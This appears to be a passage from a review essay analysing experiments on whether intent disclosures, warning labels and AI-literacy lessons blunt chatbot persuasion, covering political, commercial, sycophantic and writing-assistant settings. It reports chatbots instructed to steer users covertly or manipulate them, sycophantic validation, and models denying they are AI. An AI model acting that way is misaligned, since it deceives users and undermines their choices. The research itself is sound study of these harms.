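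People who saw the intent disclosure also found the campaign's methods less acceptable (by 0.34 points out of seven) and were more in favour of penalising the campaign (by 0.35). An honest government using a chatbot to explain a vaccination programme could face the same reaction. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr treat this as a trade-off. It gives sponsors a reason to avoid disclosing their intent unless the law requires it.

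The disclosure told participants the chatbot's position, its method and its instructions to conceal its aim all at once, so nobody knows which part worked. The concealment may have bothered them most, in which case a disclosure might have a weaker effect when the chatbot is open about its goal. Although the notice was very prominent, only 79 per cent correctly remembered it afterwards. If it affected only those people, it reduced their shift by about 8.6 points.

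### Why the identity label made no difference

Nearly all participants in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment knew they had talked with an AI chatbot, even without a label. When asked whom they had talked with, 98 per cent of the control group, which saw no label, said an AI chatbot, compared with 99 per cent of those who saw one. Almost 30 per cent of the control group wrongly remembered seeing an AI label, and 97.8 per cent of the people who did see one remembered it.

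This cannot be the whole explanation, because the label did give people new information in Gallegos and colleagues' experiment. Only 31 per cent of participants who saw no label thought that an AI had written the message. Nearly 95 per cent of those who saw the AI label believed it, yet their views shifted just as much as those of participants who saw no label. Knowing that an AI wrote a plausible argument about college sport apparently gives most people little reason to doubt it, because they can judge the argument without knowing its author, or at least feel they can.

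An image is different because its value as evidence depends on where it came from. An AI-generated picture of a flooded street, unlike a photograph, is not evidence that the street flooded. *Labeling AI-generated media online* reports two experiments in which labels on posts with AI-generated images reduced belief in the posts' main claims by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations. An identity label can therefore protect people when the source affects what they should conclude. In a chat with a campaign's bot, what they should conclude depends more on the bot's intent to persuade than on its being an AI.

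### A general warning about AI

A general warning about AI systems can be given even when a particular chatbot's aim is unknown and so can't be disclosed. Orchinik and Rand (2026) tested such a warning in two experiments with 3,208 Americans, reported in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*.

The warning was one short paragraph. It said that large language models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, and that they sometimes make honest mistakes but can also have other motives. It added, "They can be 'prompted' to persuade or manipulate", and said they may select information to emphasise one side of an issue. It did not mention what the chatbot in the experiment would do.

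In Study 1, 1,992 people discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1, which used either facts or emotional appeals. The researchers averaged people's answers to four opinion questions with their choice of which of two charities should receive a $100 donation, one that campaigns against gentrification or one that supports zoning reform. People who had read the warning moved 1.81 points less than people who had not (95 per cent interval 0.74 to 2.89).

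In Study 2, 1,216 people talked with xAI's Grok 4.5 about one of 15 contested political questions, such as whether the United States should raise the minimum wage. The general warning reduced the shift by 3.23 points (−0.04 to 6.51), just short of statistical significance. A third group read the same warning plus a specific one, which revealed that the AI had instructions to persuade them to agree (or disagree). Together, the two warnings reduced the shift by 3.50 points (0.06 to 6.93).

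The two versions did not differ significantly (p = 0.86), but the difference of 0.27 points has a margin of error of about 3 points either way. Unlike Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's equivalence test, this comparison therefore cannot rule out a meaningful difference. The specific warning could have added a useful amount of protection or taken some away.

The general warning may also have worked as well as it did because people read it immediately before the study's chatbot started arguing with them, so they could work out that it was about this chatbot. Someone who saw the same paragraph every time she opened ChatGPT to ask for a recipe would have much less reason to think it was about the chatbot she was using.

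Trust in generative AI did not change significantly, falling by 0.83 points out of 100 (interval from a fall of 2.35 to a rise of 0.69). Orchinik and Rand take this as a sign that the warning protected people from political persuasion without making them distrust AI in general. This is encouraging, but people can report the same trust in AI as before and still discount accurate arguments from the next chatbot they use.

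### Is the reduction a half or a quarter?

Without a warning, people moved an average of 8.42 points towards the AI's position. Orchinik and Rand combined their studies and concluded that warnings reduced this shift by 48.1 per cent (36.8 to 59.5). When they combined the same data in points, the reduction was 2.06 points (0.73 to 3.40). That is 24 per cent of 8.42, about half the reduction of 48.1 per cent.

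Both figures can be right because they were calculated differently. For the percentage, the researchers divided each reduction by the control group's shift for the same topic or persuasive strategy, then averaged the results. The 24 per cent comes from two separate averages, one of the reductions and one of the control group's shifts, which can weight the studies differently.

Suppose a warning halves persuasion in each of two studies:

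| | Shift without warning | Shift with warning | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study A, very precise | 4 points | 2 points | 2 points (50%) |
| Study B, imprecise | 12 points | 6 points | 6 points (50%) |

The warning halved persuasion in both studies, from 4 points to 2 in Study A and from 12 to 6 in the other, so averaging the percentages gives 50. An average in points gives more weight to the more precise study. If Study A gets 90 per cent of the weight, the average reduction is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 6, or 2.4 points. The average shift without a warning is 8 points if both studies count equally. Dividing 2.4 by 8 gives 30 per cent rather than 50 because the two averages weight the studies differently.

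Something similar happened in the real data. Study 1's estimate was about three times as precise as Study 2's. Weighting the two studies by precision gives nearly nine-tenths of the weight to Study 1, where the reduction was smaller, and produces an average reduction of about 2.0 points, close to the published 2.06. The average control shift of 8.42 has a very wide confidence interval (0.50 to 16.34), which suggests the shifts varied a lot. When results vary that much, the usual averaging method weights the studies more equally.

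The 24 per cent is therefore not a good estimate of the proportion of the shift that the warning removed. But 48 per cent may be too high, because chance can push the pooled percentage upwards. Study 2 divided its participants among 15 topics and three groups, with about 27 people in each combination. If the control group for one topic happens to move unusually far, the warning seems to remove a larger share of the shift. That topic also gets more weight in the average, because dividing by a larger shift shrinks the margin of error and makes the topic's percentage look more precise.

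A rough check suggests the same conclusion. If the warnings had removed 48 per cent of the shift in both studies, the control groups would have moved about 4 points in Study 1 and 7 in Study 2. Any average of those two shifts would be below 8.42, although the uncertainty around 8.42 is large enough to explain the difference.

The control group's shift is also an imperfect measure of persuasion. The AI usually argued against people's initial opinions, and people who give an extreme answer tend to give a more moderate one the second time, even if nobody has argued with them. A warning cannot prevent that movement, so if some of the 8.42 points came from it, the warning removed a larger share of the real persuasion than either percentage suggests. Orchinik and Rand acknowledge that the shifts are not clean estimates of persuasion, but comparing the groups with and without a warning is still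 sound because the researchers assigned people to them at random.

The reductions in points are safer to compare. The intent disclosure in the UK prevented almost 7 points of movement, two to four times as much as the warnings in the United States, which prevented about 2 to 3.5. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr used a more detailed disclosure and kept part of it visible during the chat, but they also chose policies on which people were easy to persuade, so there was more movement to prevent. "Cut persuasion in half" describes both results reasonably well but leaves out this difference in size.

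### When the chatbot is right

Most of these chatbots argued about political questions on which reasonable people disagree, so it is hard to say whether it was good that people changed their minds less. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, tested warnings about a chatbot that defended the consensus among academic economists. They recruited 2,144 Americans who held a misconception, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves. GPT-4.1 tried to correct it over three rounds, with instructions not to fabricate evidence or deceive anyone.

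Before the chat, some participants read that the training data of models like ChatGPT leaned against their own political party. A stronger version added a photograph of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with a politician from the opposing party, and true information about Altman's donations. A neutral third notice warned that AI systems may still be biased despite efforts to balance them.

Agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4 without a notice, by 0.93 points after the lighter partisan warning and by 0.86 after the stronger one. The lighter warning therefore reduced the correction by 23 per cent and the stronger one by 28 per cent. Among people who had strongly believed the misconception, 34 per cent of those who saw no notice abandoned it completely, compared with 22 per cent of those who saw the stronger warning. Both partisan warnings reduced persuasion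 significantly more than the even-handed notice did.

The stronger warning also made people write and argue more, as the intent disclosure did in the UK, but here they were arguing against information that economists consider correct. Unlike Orchinik and Rand, DiGiuseppe and Robison found that warnings slightly but significantly reduced trust in AI. Telling people that a chatbot is on the other political side may do more lasting damage to that trust than telling them that any chatbot can take a side.

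These warnings were about bias rather than intent, so the result does not show that disclosing intent would have the same effect. But it does show that people can resist good arguments with the same mental effort they use to resist bad ones. Neither Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's disclosure nor Orchinik and Rand's warning gave participants any help in telling the chatbot's true claims from its false ones.

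### Outside a single conversation

Each participant saw a notice once, or throughout one short chat. People who use a chatbot every day would see it hundreds of times and may stop reading it, as they do with cookie banners. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr accept that the effect of their disclosure may weaken as users get used to it. People would probably keep noticing a notice for longer if it appeared only on persuasive chatbots rather than on all of them, which favours intent disclosure over the general warning.

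Participants also had to stay in the conversation, the British for at least two rounds and the Americans for at least three. Of the roughly 1,000 people who reached one of Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's cards, only 15 left before the chat began, 10 of them after seeing the intent disclosure. Outside a paid survey, someone who learns that a campaign's chatbot is meant to change her opinion can close the window. The disclosure would then protect her completely from that conversation, and the experiments would have underestimated its benefit. The experiments also can't show who would stay. If mostly supporters did, the disclosure might keep a campaign from reaching the people it most wanted to persuade.

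A bigger problem is that participants may have guessed what the researchers expected. A person who reads that a chatbot will try to change her opinion, and then answers the same questions again, can easily see what the study is about. She may report less change than she feels to avoid looking gullible. Wood and Quinn suggested a similar motive for the early shifts of opinion in the forewarning experiments they reviewed. The identity card does not control for this, because it doesn't mention persuasion. The explicit disagreement in the British chats suggests that people really did resist, although someone pretending to be sceptical would disagree too.

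Real choices would be harder to explain in this way. Orchinik and Rand included a donation in Study 1 but averaged it with four opinion questions, so the overall result does not show whether the warning changed where people wanted the money to go. A later survey of participants' opinions that did not mention the chatbot would also help.

In all of these experiments, the chatbots behaved the same whether or not a notice warned people about them. A real campaign could make its chatbot push harder when there is a notice, as the advisers in Cain and colleagues' study did after disclosure. It could also instruct the chatbot to mention the notice and present it as a sign of honesty, for example by saying that it has a point of view and that users should check everything it claims.

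Disclosing intent also requires that someone intends to persuade. When Gemini insisted that Karpathy had faked his evidence, no sponsor had told it to, so there was no instruction to disclose. A general warning that chatbots may defend their own mistakes would cover such cases, but general warnings may not work against other kinds of unsponsored influence, since similar warnings have failed against flattery.

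Finally, a dishonest campaign could describe its chatbot as a neutral guide to the issue, and users would have no way to check. Participants in the British experiment, however, saw the chatbot's real instructions because the researchers had written both the instructions and the card. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr conclude that disclosures need to be binding and open to audit. An auditor would have to see the actual instructions and confirm that the campaign had not changed them afterward.

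Even a simpler rule, that chatbots must disclose they are AI, is easy to evade. *Disclosure by Design* (Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues, 2026) points out that a company building on someone else's model can leave the label off its own interface. In the paper's tests, models under ordinary instructions often admitted to being AI when asked directly. They did so much less when playing a human character, and an instruction never to admit it could suppress the admission almost entirely. A sponsor could presumably also get a chatbot to deny having an agenda. Once people expect persuasive chatbots to disclose their intent, they may also take a missing disclosure as a sign of neutrality, which would help sponsors who break the rule.

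## Experiments on warnings about sponsored advice, flattery and biased writing help

Telling British adults that a campaign's chatbot was instructed to change their opinion cut the chatbot's effect roughly in half. Similar notices reduced the AI's influence much less in experiments where it recommended a product, took the user's side in a quarrel or suggested the next words of an essay. Many people in these experiments never noticed the influence. Others thought less of the AI after a warning, but their choices and opinions shifted about as much as those of people who saw no warning.

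### A chatbot that promotes books

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, asked 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books to choose a book from a catalogue of 5,495 Kindle titles. Participants expected to receive the book, but logistical problems later forced the researchers to pay them its price instead. The software randomly marked one in five of the titles it found as sponsored, so someone choosing without influence would pick a sponsored title about 20 per cent of the time.

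Some participants used an ordinary search page that listed sponsored books first. The others talked with one of four versions of a chatbot, running on one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. The first version also put sponsored books first but described every book neutrally. The second had instructions to persuade people to choose the sponsored books. The third had the same instructions, but participants read beforehand that it would promote some books, and those books were labelled "Sponsored". The fourth had instructions to persuade people without letting them notice.

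| How participants met the sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Neutral chatbot, sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Persuading chatbot | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Persuading chatbot with warning and labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Persuading chatbot told to hide its aim | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Replacing the search page with a neutral chatbot did not significantly change the share of people who chose a sponsored book, but that share more than doubled when the chatbot was told to persuade. The five models did not differ significantly in how well they carried out this instruction.

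Hiding the chatbot's aim reduced its influence far more than disclosing it did. To avoid notice, the chatbot tailored its pitch less to the reader and described rival books more fully, which lowered its influence by about 20 points. A sponsor that cares only about this one choice would do better to accept the label than to make its chatbot subtle.

#### How much the labels could have helped

The warning and labels reduced the choice of sponsored books by 5.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. The standard errors of the two percentages are 2.4 and 2.5 points, so the standard error of the difference is √(2.4² + 2.5²), or about 3.5 points. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from a reduction of 12.5 points to an increase of 1.1, so the result doesn't rule out a useful benefit.

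People chose sponsored books 34.4 points more often with the persuading chatbot than with the neutral one, so the best estimate is that the labels removed about a sixth of its influence. They could have removed a little over a third, but are very unlikely to have removed half.

Salvi and colleagues planned a sample large enough to detect a difference of about 10 points. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 5.7-point difference, they would have needed nearly 1,200 people in each group instead of about 400. The comparison is also not fully randomised, because the people who saw no label took part in January 2026 and those who saw one took part two weeks later, in a second study. Both studies recruited people in the same way, so this probably matters little, but it adds some uncertainty that the interval doesn't include.

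One possible reason for the small effect is that the labels marked only the sponsored books, while much of the steering happened in the descriptions of the others. The chatbot added caveats to unsponsored books far more often than to sponsored ones (a gap of 55 percentage points), and it described the unsponsored books in 67 fewer words on average. Conversations with more of these caveats and cursory descriptions were more likely to end with a sponsored choice, and this association was stronger than for any kind of praise. It is only a correlation, because the models chose their own tactics as each conversation developed. A shopper who discounts praise for a book labeled "Sponsored" may still believe the chatbot when it says another book is slow in the middle.

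The models also occasionally presented sponsorship as a sign that a book was good or relevant. Readers of the sponsored blog post about small flats had drawn a similar conclusion for themselves.

#### Who noticed the promotion

Only 22.3 per cent of the people who talked with the unlabelled persuading chatbot said afterwards that they had noticed any bias or steering. Of the books that those who noticed named as promoted, 80 per cent were sponsored. The detection score in the table combines both measures by giving a zero to anyone who reported no bias.

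The labelled group's score of 35.1 per cent seems low, given that these people could see which books were sponsored. Salvi and colleagues suggest that people saw the labels without connecting them to the way the chatbot argued. Some people may instead have regarded an openly sponsored recommendation as ordinary advertising rather than bias. They would have said they noticed no bias and scored zero even if they had read every label, so the score probably understates how many people knew about the sponsorship.

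#### What people did after learning the truth

After choosing, participants could keep the book or take $1 instead. In each group, between 30 and 39 per cent kept it, and the differences among groups were not significant. This suggests that people steered by the chatbot were no less attached to their books than anyone else. Salvi and colleagues conclude that the chatbots had created genuine conviction, but that is a generous reading, since about two-thirds of the participants gave up a book priced at $2.99 or more for $1.

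The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and offered the same choice again. In all three groups that had met a persuading chatbot, the share keeping the book fell by about 5 percentage points, or roughly one in seven of those who had kept it. The fall was just as large among people who had seen the labels. If the labels had made the influence clear, the debriefing should have surprised them less. But the debriefing also called the experiment a study of AI manipulation, which sounds much worse than sponsorship, so even people who had understood the labels may have been surprised.

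The choice of book had low stakes. Sponsored titles were chosen at random, so a sponsored thriller was on average as good as any other, and people who noticed the label may reasonably have thought it unimportant.

### When following the advice costs money

Financial products allow a stricter test, because one product can be worse than another for everyone who invests the same amount. In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) had participants decide how much of a fixed income to put into an index fund each period. They then chose between two providers whose funds tracked the same index. Each provider charged a commission on every purchase and a management fee on the final value of the fund.

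A hypothetical case shows why the choice is hard. Provider A charges $1 per purchase and a 4 per cent management fee, while provider B charges $4 and 1 per cent. The market affects both funds equally, so only the fees matter. Before any growth, a $50 payment is worth $47.04 with A (49 × 0.96) and $45.54 with B (46 × 0.99), so A is better however the index performs. A $200 payment is worth $191.04 with A and $194.04 with B, so B is better. One provider is therefore the right choice for almost any given payment, even though the decision looks like a matter of taste between two kinds of fee.

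A chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-5 mini promoted one of the providers, chosen at random. Compared with people who received no advice, its users were 23.6 percentage points more likely to choose the better provider when the chatbot promoted it, and 29.3 points less likely to do so when the chatbot promoted the worse one.

Other participants used a chatbot presented as their bank's and learned that the bank had a financial interest in their decision. Another participant played the bank and earned a bonus if the investor chose the promoted provider. This chatbot influenced investors about as much as the neutrally presented one did, and the differences were small and not statistically significant.

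The experiment could have missed a modest reduction in the chatbot's effect, but probably not a halving. Half the effect would be about 12 to 15 points, and the experiment detected a smaller difference between the bank's chatbot and human advisers, who were ordinary participants paid a commission if the investor took their advice. Compared with these advisers, the chatbot raised the share of investors choosing the better provider by a further 9.9 points when it promoted that provider, and lowered it by a further 13.6 points when it promoted the worse one. Professional financial advisers were more persuasive than the ordinary participants but less persuasive than the chatbot.

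Presenting the chatbot as a bank's may have led people to trust it more about fund fees, but also to trust it less because the bank profits from their choice. Greubel and colleagues could not separate these effects because they did not test a bank's chatbot without a conflict of interest.

General distrust would not have served the investors well either. A random draw picked the promoted provider, so ignoring the chatbot would have saved some people from a mistake and deprived others of good advice. They needed to compare the fees for the amount they were investing, and knowing that the bank stood to gain does not make the comparison easier.

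### Flattery in personal advice

People who ask a chatbot about a quarrel often hope to hear that they were right, so they have little reason to be suspicious when it agrees. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49 per cent more often than humans did. In three experiments with 2,405 people, a single interaction with a sycophantic AI made participants less willing to take responsibility and repair the conflict.

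In an experiment with 1,500 people and 30 kinds of decision, Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, found that advice from an ordinary but measurably sycophantic AI model moved people away from their initial leanings on average. Most of the experts surveyed beforehand had predicted the opposite. The model favoured considerations that supported the user, but it also gave useful information, which generally outweighed the flattery. Making the model more sycophantic weakened this benefit. A warning that led people to disregard such a model completely could therefore make their decisions worse.

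#### Three labels on a flattering chatbot

Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, tested labels on a much more one-sided chatbot. They analysed data from 2,610 people who had been in a real dispute, for example over excluding someone or getting involved in someone else's business. Each person discussed the dispute over eight turns with a version of GPT-4o that had instructions to treat the user's actions as reasonable and justified. One group saw no label, and each of the others saw one of these banners above the chat throughout:

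- an identity label, "This chatbot is AI, not human"
- a sycophancy warning, which said that the AI "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong"
- the same warning plus a statement that this has been shown to harm people's relationships and well-being

The identity label made no significant difference to anything the researchers measured. Both warnings lowered moral trust in the chatbot, which concerns qualities such as honesty, by 0.18 and 0.16 standard deviations. They also lowered trust in its performance and ratings of its objectivity, each by 0.11, and made people less likely to want to use it again.

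These changes are small. Some of the fall in perceived objectivity may also come from people repeating what they had just read, since a banner saying that a chatbot agrees with users when they are wrong practically tells them the chatbot isn't objective.

Ibrahim and colleagues measured influence by asking people how far they thought they were in the right, and whether they should apologise, do something to make things better or change something about themselves. A label that protected people from flattery would lower the first answer and raise the others. The table gives the differences from the group with no label, in standard deviations, with 95 per cent confidence intervals.

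| Label | Belief that one was in the right | Intention to repair the conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Identity label | −0.05 (−0.15 to 0.06) | 0.03 (−0.08 to 0.14) |
| Sycophancy warning | −0.08 (−0.19 to 0.03) | 0.06 (−0.05 to 0.17) |
| Sycophancy warning with harms | −0.09 (−0.20 to 0.02) | −0.01 (−0.12 to 0.09) |

Every interval includes zero, so none of the labels reliably helped, but this alone doesn't show that they made no meaningful difference. Before the experiment, Ibrahim and colleagues set 0.15 standard deviations as the smallest effect worth caring about. By that rule, a label counts as ineffective only if its interval excludes an improvement of that size.

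Two of the six results clearly meet this standard, since neither the identity label nor the warning with harms improved people's intention to repair the conflict by as much as 0.15. The identity label's effect on feeling in the right is borderline because its interval ends at −0.15 after rounding. The other three results are inconclusive because their intervals extend past the limit.

Even the most favourable of these possibilities is a modest improvement. If answers on the seven-point scale had a standard deviation of 1.5 points, 0.20 standard deviations would be 0.3 points.

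The gap between judging the chatbot and being influenced by it is also less clear than the paper's title implies. The warning that included harms lowered perceived objectivity by 0.11, which was significant, and participants' belief that they were in the right by 0.09, which was not. These estimates are almost the same, and the difference could easily be chance. The evidence for a gap is better for the intention to repair the conflict, because the same warning reduced moral trust by 0.16 but raised that intention by at most 0.09.

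Every chatbot in this experiment was sycophantic, so the experiment can't show what share of the flattery's effect the labels removed. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) compared a sycophantic AI with a neutral one that offered several perspectives, a design better suited to measuring that share. Adding labels to both kinds of chatbot would show whether a warning weakens the effect of flattery in particular or of everything the chatbot says.

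Warnings may also fail in political discussions. Ibrahim and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Marvel and Ju, *Inoculating citizens against sycophancy in large language models*, as showing that warning labels did not reduce the overconfidence that sycophantic AI causes in these discussions. If the labels only described sycophancy, they were a test of warnings rather than of the inoculation that the title suggests.

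#### Recognising flattery in someone else's chat

People can tell flattery from support when they judge it as observers. In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026), participants rated AI replies to personal and work conflicts at five levels, from critical to extremely sycophantic. They perceived more sycophancy at each higher level, with an especially large jump from supportive to sycophantic replies. Excessive validation made the AI seem biased, too eager to please and less reliable. People tolerated it somewhat more in personal relationship conflicts, where the most extreme replies seemed warmer again.

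These participants judged replies that the researchers had designed to differ in sycophancy. In a real conversation, a user sees one reply at a time, about his own behaviour, with no more critical version to compare it with. PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average* describes experiments in which people tended to see sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and disagreeable ones as highly biased. Asking users whether a chatbot seems biased may therefore measure little more than whether it agrees with them.

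### Suggestions in the middle of a sentence

A writing assistant can shift people's opinions without holding a conversation with them. *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023) describes an experiment in which the researcher Maurice Jakesch asked more than 1,500 people to write a paragraph on whether social media is good for society. Some used an AI assistant that was biased for or against social media. They were twice as likely as people writing without AI to produce a paragraph that matched the assistant's bias, and significantly more likely to say they held that view.

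In *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (2026), Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues later tested whether warnings could prevent this. According to Asia Business Daily's *AI Editing Changes Thinking Too... Warnings About Biased Writing Prove Ineffective*, 2,582 people wrote about contested social issues with biased autocomplete suggestions. For example, someone writing about whether the death penalty should be legal might see a suggestion that it should not be.

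The suggestions moved people's attitudes towards the AI's position. Scientific American reports that this included people who used none of the suggested text. Participants generally did not think the suggestions were biased or notice that their thinking had changed.

The researchers warned some participants before they wrote and debriefed others afterwards, but neither measure reduced the shift in opinions. In Neuroscience News' *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions*, Williams-Ceci says this surprised the team because both measures had protected people from misinformation in earlier research.

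The comparison with misinformation may be part of the problem. Scientific American reports that participants were warned about possible exposure to misinformation, while Asia Business Daily reports that they were warned about bias. If participants were watching for false claims, they had no reason to reject a suggestion that the death penalty is cruel, because that is a moral judgment, not a factual error.

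The debriefing's failure is harder to explain. The debriefing that worked in Costello and colleagues' conspiracy experiment came with a detailed rebuttal, but a writer who learns only that her assistant was biased has to work out which points in her paragraph she would have made without it.

#### Do people persuade themselves by writing?

According to Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes*, the researchers' explanation is that users effectively write the biased views themselves. Psychologists have found that writing in favour of a position can change the writer's attitude to it. A warning about the AI might do little to prevent this, because the argument now seems to be the writer's own.

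The experiment partly tested this explanation. Biased suggestions shaped opinions more than arguments that people only read did, as the explanation predicts. But the suggestions could also have had a stronger effect because people pay closer attention to text that appears while they are writing a sentence.

The shift among people who accepted none of the suggested words counts against the explanation, but not decisively, because they could have rejected the wording and still written down the idea. *Reactive Writers* (2026) used logs from 1,291 writing sessions and found that writers working with AI stop searching their memories for ideas and start evaluating and elaborating on what the AI presents. A writer who would have begun with deterrence may spend her paragraph on wrongful convictions because that idea appeared on the screen first. This could change her opinion even if she rejects the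 suggested sentence. To find out how much the act of writing contributes, researchers could show two groups the same suggestions and have only one of them write about the topic.

### Explanations that researchers have and have not tested

Ibrahim and colleagues propose that flattery works through feelings, such as being understood and cared for, while a label changes only what people consciously think of the chatbot. Their data fit this idea, because neither warning made people feel less understood or validated. They also cite research suggesting that flattery from humans still affects people's behaviour after they recognise it as insincere. But their experiment did not vary how understood people felt, so it could not show that this feeling caused the influence.

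The third experiment that PsyPost describes came closer to testing this, and its result suggests the opposite. Sycophantic chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain mainly by presenting one-sided facts, while validation mainly explained why people enjoyed the conversations. If the same holds for personal advice, how warm the chatbot's tone is would matter less than whether it mentions the other person's side. But it might not, because the chatbot has only the user's account of a quarrel and so has few facts to select from.

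People may also accept that chatbots flatter users but assume the warning is meant for other people. Ibrahim and colleagues did not test this either. The best evidence for this is still Sagarin and colleagues' work on the illusion of invulnerability in advertising. A warning about sycophancy could show users that they are vulnerable too by having them tell the chatbot about a quarrel, then retell it from the other person's point of view and see the chatbot take that side as well.

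Finally, Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that a label gives people a false sense of understanding how the AI works, which could lead them to rely on it more. Their results offer little support for this. The warnings made people less inclined to use the chatbot again, and five of the six estimates of influence lean slightly toward the warnings helping.

These results may differ from those of the political experiments because people are more motivated to resist when they have a view to defend. A voter who learns that a chatbot will argue against her view has a reason to prepare objections. Consistent with this, the warnings that DiGiuseppe and Robison tested worked better when they described the chatbot as biased against the reader's own party. Someone warned that a chatbot may flatter him would have to prepare objections to his own views, and a person browsing for a novel may have no opinion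 to defend. None of these experiments varied this motive directly, and the explanation fits the writing experiment less well because many people already have firm views on the death penalty.

Warnings may also work better when people can check the AI's answer. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias* reports three experiments in which participants judged whether a patient had a disease from the proportion of dark and light cells in a tissue sample. After 60 samples, many of them with AI advice, they judged 25 more without it. A warning about errors in the AI's recommendations reduced how much of its bias they adopted. Participants had the rule and could see the cells, so they were able to check the advice when the warning gave them a reason to. A shopper who distrusts a chatbot's remark about a novel would have to read the novel to check it.

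## Experiments that teach people about AI before they meet a persuasive one

A lesson can explain why chatbots produce false or one-sided answers and give people practice in dealing with them, whereas a notice takes seconds to read and leaves users to work out what to do. Educators call the result of such lessons AI literacy, meaning that people understand how AI systems work and can use them sensibly. Orchinik and Rand also call their one-paragraph warning an AI literacy intervention, but most lessons take between a few minutes and two hours. Researchers have more often tested whether such lessons help people catch an AI's mistakes than whether they help people resist its arguments.

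### Playing the part of a language model

Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Train Yourself as an LLM*, tested a lesson against an AI that really tried to influence people. Their game, LLMimic, takes about 15 minutes. The player acts as a language model and goes through the three stages of its training:

1. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next word or piece of a word. The player sees an unfinished sentence with several possible continuations and their probabilities, and picks one. A good choice lowers the "loss", a score for how wrong the model is. Later examples show that a model can pick up gender stereotypes and manipulative language from the text it learns from.
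2. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to imitate sample answers. One sample suggests that New York was once the capital of the United States, so the player has to name New York as the capital to score well. This shows how faulty training data can lead to false answers. The player also picks a persuasive message about losing weight that follows the samples.
3. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a model learns to give the kind of answer that people prefer. The player sees which of two answers ranks higher and chooses it. Personalised persuasion ranks high, and so does refusing a harmful request.

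The researchers recruited American adults in December 2025 and analysed data from 274 of them. About half played LLMimic, and the others watched an 11-minute video on the history of AI. Each person then talked with one of three chatbots. One asked for a donation to the charity Save the Children. Another had instructions to manipulate the person into handing over money for no particular cause. The third helped people book a hotel in New York and steered them towards one it marked as "Featured". Participants imagined having $100, or a hotel budget of $200 a night, and spent no real money.

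| What the chatbot wanted | Complied after the video | Complied after LLMimic |
|---|---|---|
| A donation to charity | 76% (41 of 54) | 69% (36 of 52) |
| Money for no stated cause | 32% (11 of 34) | 26% (11 of 42) |
| A booking at the promoted hotel | 60% (27 of 45) | 45% (21 of 47) |
| All three combined | 59% (79 of 133) | 48% (68 of 141) |

After adjusting for people's backgrounds, Fan and colleagues found that LLMimic lowered the odds of being persuaded by 42 per cent (p = .045). The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not, so the chance of being persuaded fell by less than 42 per cent. A 59 per cent chance is odds of about 1.46 to 1. Lowering those odds by 42 per cent gives about 0.85 to 1, or a 46 per cent chance. The adjusted result therefore means that the chatbots persuaded a little under a quarter fewer people.

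#### How strong the result is

The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from a 66 per cent reduction in the odds to a 1 per cent reduction, so the data are consistent with a large benefit or almost none. The result also depends on the statistical adjustments. Without them, the two groups differ by 11 percentage points, with an interval from about −1 to 23. The gap is partly because more of the LLMimic players, by chance, met the chatbot that demanded money, which persuaded few people in either group. If both groups had met the three chatbots equally often, the gap would have been about 9 points. Another analysis in the same paper, which looked for the reasons behind the effect, gave a p-value of .053 for the total effect, just above the usual .05 threshold.

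The researchers registered their plan in advance, which makes it less likely that they picked the analysis that made their results look best. But this is one fairly small experiment, and a repeat could easily find no effect.

The control group makes the result harder to interpret. Its video also lowered people's trust in AI, by about as much as LLMimic did, and both groups then took a short quiz which mentioned that language models can personalise persuasive messages. LLMimic might therefore look better against a group that had learned nothing. But unlike the video, LLMimic was interactive, offered an AI tutor and included examples of persuasion. If those examples made the difference, learning how a model predicts words may have been unnecessary.

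Fan and colleagues tested whether the lesson worked by improving AI literacy or reducing trust, and found no evidence for either explanation. LLMimic players rated their own AI literacy higher than the video group did, but people with higher ratings were no harder to persuade. The improvement was mostly in areas such as explaining how AI learns from data. Players were not significantly more confident that they could notice AI influencing them or prevent it. Self-ratings are a crude measure, so real knowledge could still have helped, but the experiment does not show why the lesson worked.

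#### Charity and manipulation

A good lesson would make people more resistant to the manipulative chatbot but not to a reasonable charity appeal. LLMimic reduced compliance by about 7 percentage points for the charity and 6 for the manipulative chatbot. None of the changes, including a larger one for the hotel, was statistically significant. Fan and colleagues accept that the lesson may make people more resistant to persuasion whatever its purpose.

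The amounts people gave look more like discernment. Among those who paid anything, LLMimic players gave more to the charity than the video group did ($72 against $63) and less to the manipulative chatbot ($43 against $61). Including people who gave nothing, the average donation to charity was about $50 after LLMimic and $47 after the video, while the average payment to the manipulative chatbot was about $11 after LLMimic and $20 after the video. But only 22 people paid the manipulative chatbot, and the difference could easily be due to chance. The researchers had also told everyone who met that chatbot, including the control group, to be cautious with their money.

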